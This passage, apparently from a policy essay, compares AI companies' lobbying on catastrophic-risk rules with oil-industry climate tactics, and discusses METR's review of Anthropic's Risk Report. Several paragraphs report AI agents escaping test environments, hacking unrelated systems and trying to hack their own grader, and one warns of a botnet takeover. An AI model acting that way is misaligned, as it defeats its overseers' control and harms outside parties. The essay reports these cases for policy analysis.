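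In 2026 some of this behaviour occurred outside the laboratory. In December, Reuters summarised a Bloomberg report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Butterick (2026) had written in September, in *Big AI to humanity*, that such escapes were happening. Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, otherwise regards science-fiction scenarios of AI catastrophe as unhelpful.

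Loss of control is therefore no longer purely hypothetical. An AI catastrophe is still hypothetical, and the escapes do not show how likely one is. Climate scientists could use physics to forecast a larger warming from a small measured one, but AI researchers have no comparable theory linking a hacked computer to a disaster. The incidents do weaken the case for waiting, because they show that developers cannot always contain the systems they are testing. Anyone who asked in 2024 for evidence that AI systems could escape their developers' control now has some, and should say whether it has changed their view.

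Other evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report that AI systems are improving rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, but much more slowly at open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This result counts against the prediction that AI will soon take over its own development, at least for the models they tested. They plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models, which could prove them wrong.

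## Which lobbying tactics have AI companies used against binding rules?

AI companies and their investors have warned that regulation would let China win the AI race, pressed the federal government to override state AI laws, supported a limit on their liability for mass deaths, and spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. But they have not acted as a single industry. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on at least two bills about catastrophic risk.

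### Counting tactics in the news

Critics often call this kind of lobbying regulatory capture, the process by which rules and regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways in which AI companies might bring it about and sorted them into five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations
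- conflicts of interest, such as officials taking jobs with companies they used to oversee
- influence over the market, such as writing technical standards through industry groups
- evasion of the law, by ignoring it, stretching its meaning or retaliating against whistleblowers
- influence over research and public debate, such as funding academics or playing down harms

The researchers then looked for these tactics in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from around four policy events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. Two readers labelled each article separately, then discussed their disagreements.

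They recorded 249 instances. In 49 of the articles, they also found an argument used to justify the tactic. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in "the AI race".

These totals describe what journalists reported, and they depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Applying the labels also took a lot of judgement. Before the two readers discussed their choices, they had picked exactly the same tactics for 21 articles and no tactics in common for 35. One label applies to officials who repeat the industry's position and give little weight to other positions, even if they have good reasons to agree with the industry.

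Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how far capture extends or whether the tactics changed any policy. Without that evidence, their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency is hard to justify.

News reports are also likely to miss influence that companies exert in private. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy. The experts described companies shaping which issues politicians discuss, funding academics, controlling information, influencing the media and benefiting from their high status. A company can do all of these without disputing that AI is dangerous. Interviews can uncover influence that leaves no public record, but they rely on what experts believe and don't measure how often companies use each tactic.

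Neither study separates rules on catastrophic risk from other rules. The table does so for the main tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Rules at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning that China will win | A political fund's launch statement, August 2025 | AI regulation in general |
| Preemption, or overriding state laws | The same fund's campaign for one national rulebook, 2025–26 | All state AI laws, including those on catastrophic risk |
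| Limiting liability | OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill, April 2026 | Catastrophic risk |
| Voluntary pledges | A safety agreement that six executives signed, autumn 2026 | Catastrophic risk and computer security |
| Seeking exemptions | Google's work on state chatbot bills, September 2026 | Chatbot safety |
| Complaining about local rules | Meta's statement on training AI in Europe, June 2024 | Privacy |
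| Advertising | Meta's campaign in Iowa and New Mexico, 2025 | Data centres |
| Spending against a critic | The campaign against Alex Bores, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk |

### "China will win"

*AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a fund set up by AI investors and executives, warned at its launch that China might come to dominate AI. The warning resembles the 1997 advertisements about China's exemption from the Kyoto Protocol. The argument is that a rule would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the rule prevents.

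Whether the first step holds depends on the rule. Suppose, to use invented figures, that American companies are six months ahead. An audit that delays every release by one month shortens their lead by one month, but the loss does not grow, because they can work on the next model while auditors check the last one. A rule that slows development by a fifth shortens the lead by 2.4 months every year and eliminates it in two and a half years. The argument is therefore much stronger against limits on development than against audits or incident reports.

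The third step is the most doubtful when applied to catastrophic risk. If nobody knows how to control a very powerful AI system, having an American company build it first does not protect Americans from it. But if the main danger is deliberate misuse by a hostile government, an American lead may protect them. As with Kyoto, even someone who accepts all three steps has a reason to seek limits that bind both countries.

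### One national rulebook

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The usual argument for a single rulebook is that companies cannot easily follow different rules in every state. Birhane and colleagues found complaints about unclear or fragmented rules in 7 of the 100 articles they examined. OpenAI has made a milder case for national rules. It worked with legislators in California and New York on safety laws, and said it hoped that state laws would "inform a national framework".

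The complaint about fragmented rules is reasonable, since submitting the same information on three different state forms adds work without adding safety. A federal law as strict as the state laws it replaced would solve that problem. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the fund backed preempting state laws without an equivalent federal standard. This would affect far more than catastrophic risk, because states also regulate AI in areas such as therapy and children's safety.

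In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI. Six months later, Illinois and other states were passing more AI laws (Levy 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*), although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban.

### Who pays for a catastrophe?

In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit when people could sue AI developers over "critical harms". These included death or serious injury to 100 or more people, and property damage above $1 billion. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the bill would protect developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also cover cases in which AI helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon.

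OpenAI said the Illinois bill would reduce "the risk of serious harm" while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically makes companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

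The threshold could have let a developer owe less for injuring more people. If a careless developer's product seriously injured 99 people and each could recover $5 million, the developer could owe $495 million. If the product seriously injured 100 people, the developer could owe nothing, provided it had published its reports.

A liability shield also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A company that must pay for the disaster saves $50 million on average (0.005 × $10 billion), so the precaution is worth buying. A company with a shield saves none of it, although it would still want to protect its reputation.

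OpenAI's concern about access has some merit. A developer that earns only a small part of a product's benefits but pays for all of its harm might hold back something useful. Lawsuits also offer poor protection against the worst outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so neither could pay for more than about 1 per cent of a $100 trillion catastrophe. But that is a reason to keep liability and add other rules.

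SB 3444 was narrower than the liability shield that Republicans in Congress have proposed for oil companies, which has no exception for recklessness or deceit. The experts Munis interviewed thought the Illinois bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children.

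OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a third Illinois bill, SB 315, before the legislature passed it in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it that summer (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). It requires independent auditors to check the safety practices of developers of the most advanced models every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). OpenAI therefore supported a binding rule on catastrophic risk in the same state and spring in which it sought protection from lawsuits. Audits take developers some time and money but do not stop them from building or selling anything.

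The agreement did not extend to a Massachusetts Senate proposal for more frequent checks, which would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with Google and OpenAI over the proposal.

### Pledges and exemptions

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and five other technology executives signed an AI safety agreement with President Trump. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* that they promised to accept independent audits and to prevent AI systems from gaining unexpected access to other systems. It contrasted the promise with Brockman's donation to Leading the Future.

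Companies sometimes defend self-regulation by arguing that legislators do not understand the technology. One argument in Birhane and colleagues' sample was that companies "are better placed to uncover problems". They often are, because they can examine their own unreleased models, but that is not a reason to make a promise to look for problems voluntary. A company can abandon a voluntary pledge, as BP abandoned its production target, whereas Illinois can enforce its audit law against a company that changes its mind.

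Tobacco companies adopted voluntary codes to head off legislation, but no document has emerged to show that the signatories had the same aim for this agreement. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit law is evidence that it did not have that aim.

Companies can also weaken a law by helping to write it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that the company was working on bills in several states while seeking exemptions for some of its main products. These bills respond to harms such as the suicide of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had used AI chatbots, not to possible catastrophes.

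An example closer to catastrophic risk comes from Europe, where industry took part in drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models under the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts grew weaker until the protections for human rights became optional. The weakening is consistent with industry influence, but it does not show which changes the companies asked for or why officials agreed.

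### Copyright, privacy and data centres

Evasion of the law was the most frequent category outside public debate in the capture study. It covered plain violations and disputed interpretations of copyright, privacy, competition and labour law. Companies have had more opportunity to break these older laws than rules on catastrophic risk, most of which are new or still proposals.

The label also covers conduct that a court might find lawful. In two cases about copyright and privacy, both readers agreed that a company had disregarded the law, but only one reader recorded that the company publicly claimed to have obeyed it.

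In June 2024 Meta said that European restrictions would leave its AI unable to "accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics on social media". Birhane and colleagues call this self-contradictory, because Meta was using regional differences to argue against regional rules. But the two positions are compatible, because a model may need local data to understand a language and people may still be entitled to refuse to supply it.

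Companies have promoted data centres directly to the public. In 2025 Meta spent millions of dollars on advertisements that presented data centres as a benefit to farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. In September 2026 a group backed by Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen said it had $50 million for similar campaigns, starting in three closely contested states.

### A fund modelled on crypto's

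Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million by its own account. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Other backers included Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Meta announced a separate super PAC for California the same month.

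The super PAC Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry fund that spent heavily in 2024 to defeat critics and reward allies in both parties. Leading the Future said it would oppose candidates who did not support AI's growth. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, adds that it campaigned against candidates who wanted to pause data centre construction.

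Supporters of stricter rules then formed a rival network, Public First. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on the condition that none of the money went to elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Such a condition has a limited effect, because a donation for other work can free up other donors' money for campaigning.

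Campaign Legal Center calculates in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 elections. The total includes Anthropic's donations in support of regulation, so it does not measure spending against regulation. Campaign Legal Center wants to limit corporate money in elections and objects to such spending whichever policy it supports. It compares the AI industry with the oil and drug industries, but oil companies did not fund a comparable campaign for limits on oil.

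### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI models. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. The race accounted for about 42 per cent of the two networks' spending on primaries that year.

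Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Bores's side spent more, so the result is weak evidence that Leading the Future's money worked. The result also did little for the fund's aims, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The fund's campaign may still have discouraged other legislators from proposing similar laws, but nobody has measured that.

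Paying for advertisements against a politician is lawful and differs from punishing an employee who speaks out. Birhane and colleagues also give examples of retaliation, but these concern other subjects. They cite a 2025 *Washington Post* investigation of Meta's research on children's safety in virtual reality, and the US government's decision to refuse visas to five people, including British campaigners on social media.

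### Donors withdraw

Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million and had given half by the autumn of 2026. At the end of September, he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the rest, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to describe the staff protest that preceded his statement.

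Conway also came to regret his donation, according to Jay Carney, who works for him. Conway had made a similar break in 2024, when he left Fairshake after it paid for advertisements against a Democratic senator.

Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left, which together make up about half of the $100 million it had announced. The shortfall is partly money Brockman had promised but not paid.

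Some of Leading the Future's spending had little to do with its original purpose, including $200,000 in support of Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. New groups joined the other side. Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, and Public First gave another $3 million to a fund backing Scott Wiener, who had written California's SB 1047.

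Hashim and Irwin attribute these problems to the fund's decision to oppose rules that most voters want. They are not detached, since their publication's reporting on OpenAI and the fund reportedly helped provoke the staff protest.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates who were almost certain to win. Its largest spending on a close race was in South Carolina, where two linked funds spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

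Spending on safe seats makes a fund look more influential than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the fund Fairshake won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The overall success rate was 91 per cent, although most of the winners would have won without the money.

Crypto and AI funds backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. About two-thirds of the money in her totals came from crypto, so the totals are less informative about AI than the headline suggests. AI funds on both sides spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

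Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them, according to a *Fortune* count that Stan cites. Democrats won control of Congress that night, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. A general swing against Republicans would explain those losses even if AI policy had no effect.

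Votes on data centres are better evidence of public opinion because people were voting on the issue itself. They opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. However, a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that the 70 per cent of Americans who oppose a data centre in their area mainly worry about the environment and their quality of life. A voter could reject a data centre for those reasons without having a view on catastrophic risk.

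## Where does the comparison between AI and oil companies fail?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Oil companies issued no such warning while they were disputing climate science, which is the most obvious objection to comparing the two industries. Others concern the state of the evidence, who would be harmed, the divisions among AI companies and how regulation affects competition.

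### AI companies announce the danger themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

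Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

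Critics reply that acknowledging a danger while continuing to expand is a form of delay. In a 1997 speech, BP's John Browne acknowledged the climate risk and forecast rising oil sales. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

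The waiting period would be a substantial restraint, though, because it would delay the next model. Suppose engineers work twice as fast with the new model as with the old one, and could build the next model in 180 days at the faster speed. During a 75-day wait with the old model, they would do only 37.5 days' worth of that work, so the next model would take about 218 days, a fifth longer. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but without specifying what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

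Some oil companies, like AI companies, have supported limits in principle. Shell backed Kyoto's binding targets, and BP endorsed carbon pricing but funded the campaign against Washington State's carbon fee in 2018. AI companies' support will face a similar test if a bill with a waiting period comes close to passing. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have so far met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

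### A forecast without measurements

Exxon's managers also had only a forecast in 1982, but scientists could compare it with new temperatures every year. Nobody can do the same for an AI catastrophe. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, Amodei's botnet warning at least has a date, so by September 2027 people can ask whether AI agents have become capable of such an attack.

This difference makes it harder to accuse AI executives of denial. An oil company that called human influence on the climate unproven in 2005 was contradicting well-established findings. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work", his argument was weak, but it contradicted other people's judgement rather than a measurement.

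Uncertainty is still a poor reason to wait. The energy policy magazine Resources applies Martin Weitzman's argument about small chances of catastrophe to AI. It adds that the worst climate dangers are decades or centuries away, while some experts expect the worst dangers from AI within several years. That shorter timeline leaves much less time to collect proof, though it also means people would discover a false alarm sooner.

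### Harm that would reach the makers

AI executives have a personal reason for caution that oil executives mostly lacked. A loss of control over AI could kill them along with everyone else, while the worst effects of warming would come after the oil executives' deaths and fall hardest on poorer people.

But each company's decision may change that personal danger very little. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the company stays in the race and 4.8 per cent if it leaves, because its rivals would carry on. Staying adds 0.2 percentage points to the executive's risk of death and may bring enormous wealth and influence. Someone who sincerely fears AI could still choose to stay. If executives at every company reason this way, all the companies continue, even if all the executives would prefer a general slowdown.

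Resources also argues that without federal rules, no company has a reason to slow down. Personal fear may explain why some executives ask for rules that bind everyone, but it is weak evidence of how they will behave without them.

### Divided companies and worried staff

People in the technology industry have never agreed on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI becoming as capable as people. In July 2026, by contrast, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

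Oil companies were divided too. BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition in the late 1990s but kept investing heavily in oil and gas, which shows that a split in an industry can change what companies say about a danger without changing what they produce.

AI companies' employees may have more influence than oil companies' scientists did. Exxon's Roger Cohen warned colleagues of catastrophe in 1981, but the public learned of his warning only decades later. AI employees have protested openly and can easily find work elsewhere. Amodei says that other companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic instead. He has an interest in believing this, but Brockman's decision to stop funding Leading the Future after a staff protest is independent evidence that employees can change what a company's leaders do. The July letter demanded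 less, because it asked for the means to slow down later, so an employee could sign it and keep building more powerful models.

### Who would gain from safety rules?

A limit on carbon emissions shrinks the market for every oil company. AI safety rules could leave demand for AI unchanged but burden some companies more than others. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 25 per cent at a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Large AI companies could therefore profit from safety rules, whereas oil companies had strong reason to fight emissions limits.

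David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more generally that the companies with the most at stake tend to shape any law written for a new technology, because they are the best organised and the public follows the issue too little to resist. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm.

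Whether a rule protects large companies depends on whom it covers. The last column of the table is an assessment of the likely effect, not a measurement.

| Measure | Supporters | Likely effect on competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly audits in Illinois (SB 315) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Little burden on small companies, because it covers only developers of the most advanced models |
| Limit on liability in Illinois (SB 3444) | OpenAI | Helps the developers with the most to lose in court |
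| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Amodei | Helps the leader keep its place among the companies that must wait, but lets those further behind catch up |
| Limits on chip exports to China | Anthropic | Holds back Chinese rivals |
| Federal law overriding state laws | Leading the Future, and Anthropic in part | Saves money for every developer the state laws cover |

Sacks's charge is weak against the audit law. A company that can afford to train one of the most advanced models can afford an audit, and smaller companies don't need one. His charge is stronger against export controls, although Anthropic also gives up revenue by refusing to sell to companies based in China. Of the measures in the table, the liability limit most plainly serves a large incumbent, and it does so by weakening the general law that Dickinson wants to rely on.

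Karpf makes a related complaint from the opposite political direction. He objects that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage. Such a rule would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. But any company that adopts a good practice early gains an advantage when the law later requires it, so the advantage alone doesn't show that the practice is useless or the motive insincere.

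### Is the warning itself the strategy?

Some critics go further and argue that the industry uses talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril, who writes for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, points to the timing. In March 2023, while Europe was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, then ignored it. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril compares this to Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system that he says Musk used to undermine California's plans for a high-speed railway.

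He doubts that executives secretly agreed on a plan. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because a sincere warning that happened to distract politicians would look the same.

The timing of the warnings counts against the idea that companies invented them to avoid regulation. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was already working on AI's risks in 2016. Neither had a product to protect from regulation at the time. Altman later played down the danger when OpenAI was growing fast, which suggests that he did not find the warnings good for business at that stage.

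The warnings also helped bring about rules for AI companies. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. The final 2024 law did, with extra duties for the makers of the models that posed the greatest risks. Lobbyists weakened parts of the law, but any campaign to spare the makers of general-purpose models from such duties failed.

Political spending is the clearest evidence on whether the industry as a whole is trying to profit from fear of AI. Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, who had co-written a law on catastrophic risk, and its backers would hardly have done that if their strategy depended on such laws. Anthropic and Amodei funded the other side, so they could conceivably be trying to profit from fear. But Anthropic also backed the Illinois bill that would have made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children,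 which is the kind of present harm the warnings supposedly distract from.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a narrower argument about safety research. They describe a loop in how companies talk about evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do:

1. Companies present the tests as rigorous, so the public can trust voluntary rules that rely on them.
2. They also call the science of testing young, so it is too early for detailed laws.
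3. They pay for more research, which makes the tests look more rigorous and the voluntary rules more trustworthy.

In 2024, for example, Amodei wrote of California's SB 1047 that the immaturity of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar argument to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which depended on income from the banks whose bonds they rated. They don't claim that the tests are useless. They show how such arguments could influence lawmakers, but they don't measure whether the arguments did.

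A test may be good enough to show that a developer should be careful but too crude to write into law. The danger is that a company can call the science young forever, just as Exxon's Lee Raymond could always say that the climate debate was unfinished. In Anthropic's case, that argument did not go on forever, because two years later Amodei himself was asking for detailed legislation.

### Building it first to make it safe

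Oil companies call themselves part of the solution to climate change, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about AI. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company at the front of the field can develop safety methods that others copy, attract the best staff and give the public better information. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The argument for a careful company joining the AI industry depends more on its influence over its rivals than on its own care. An oil company causes only a share of global warming, but a single AI developer could cause an entire catastrophe. If four companies each have a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the combined chance is about 3.9 per cent. Adding a fifth company with half that risk raises the combined chance to about 4.4 per cent. To leave the world no worse off, the newcomer has to get each of the other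 four to cut its risk by about an eighth, or by more if the newcomer's arrival makes them hurry.

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stronger safeguards if tests showed its models had reached certain levels of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks, which is some evidence that Anthropic influenced them. But like many net-zero pledges, these frameworks leave the hardest steps for the future. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance that its policy "will not alter current uses of Claude", the company's AI model.

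The commitments have also weakened. The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among nine complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Others include deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill, leaked from Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI laws. Amodei said the company needed the flexibility and called the computing deals ordinary business, but conceded that it could have handled the draft bill better. BP had likewise struggled to keep a promise that its rivals had not made.

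Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had delayed the release of a powerful model called Mythos, put strict biological safeguards on its models and supported a California safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, although he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Such costs are better evidence of sincerity than a framework is, but none of these decisions limits how capable Anthropic's next model may be.

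Anthropic's claim is more credible than the oil companies' in one respect, because safety researchers need advanced models to study, whereas BP did not need to pump more oil to learn how to build solar farms. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to make AI safer would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The need for advanced models is a good reason to build a powerful model and examine it, but a weaker reason to sell it widely or start on its successor straight away.

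### What METR found behind Anthropic's claims

The public learned what oil companies said in private mostly from leaks, lawsuits and archives, often decades later. Anthropic has let outsiders compare some of its public claims with private evidence within months. In August 2026 it published a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models, the *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". A misaligned model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The company rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

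METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

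METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted much of the reasoning behind it. The doubt is important because if a model is safe mainly due to its limited abilities, a more capable one may not be safe.

The review was also limited. METR's staff called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but asked only for minor changes that did not affect its conclusions.

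METR got much closer access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company had said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company expressed less certainty in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

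METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Readers cannot check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A company would have good reason to keep such information from rivals whether it feared a race or simply wanted to win.

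Anthropic's conduct still compares well with the Global Climate Coalition's. The coalition cut its advisers' criticism of climate sceptics from a document in 1995, and the *New York Times* reported this in 2009. METR published its disagreements with Anthropic within three months of the company's report. Anthropic also admitted problems that outsiders might never have found, including an eleven-month gap in an automated filter related to chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing alarming information it did not have to reveal, provided it did not leave out the worst.

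Other critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, but it does not extend this rule to friendships. METR's blunt criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it so far.

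Karpf's objection is more serious. Amodei compares evaluators like METR to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Amodei's proposed law would put evaluators inside every leading AI company, and their independence would then depend largely on who chose them and who paid them.
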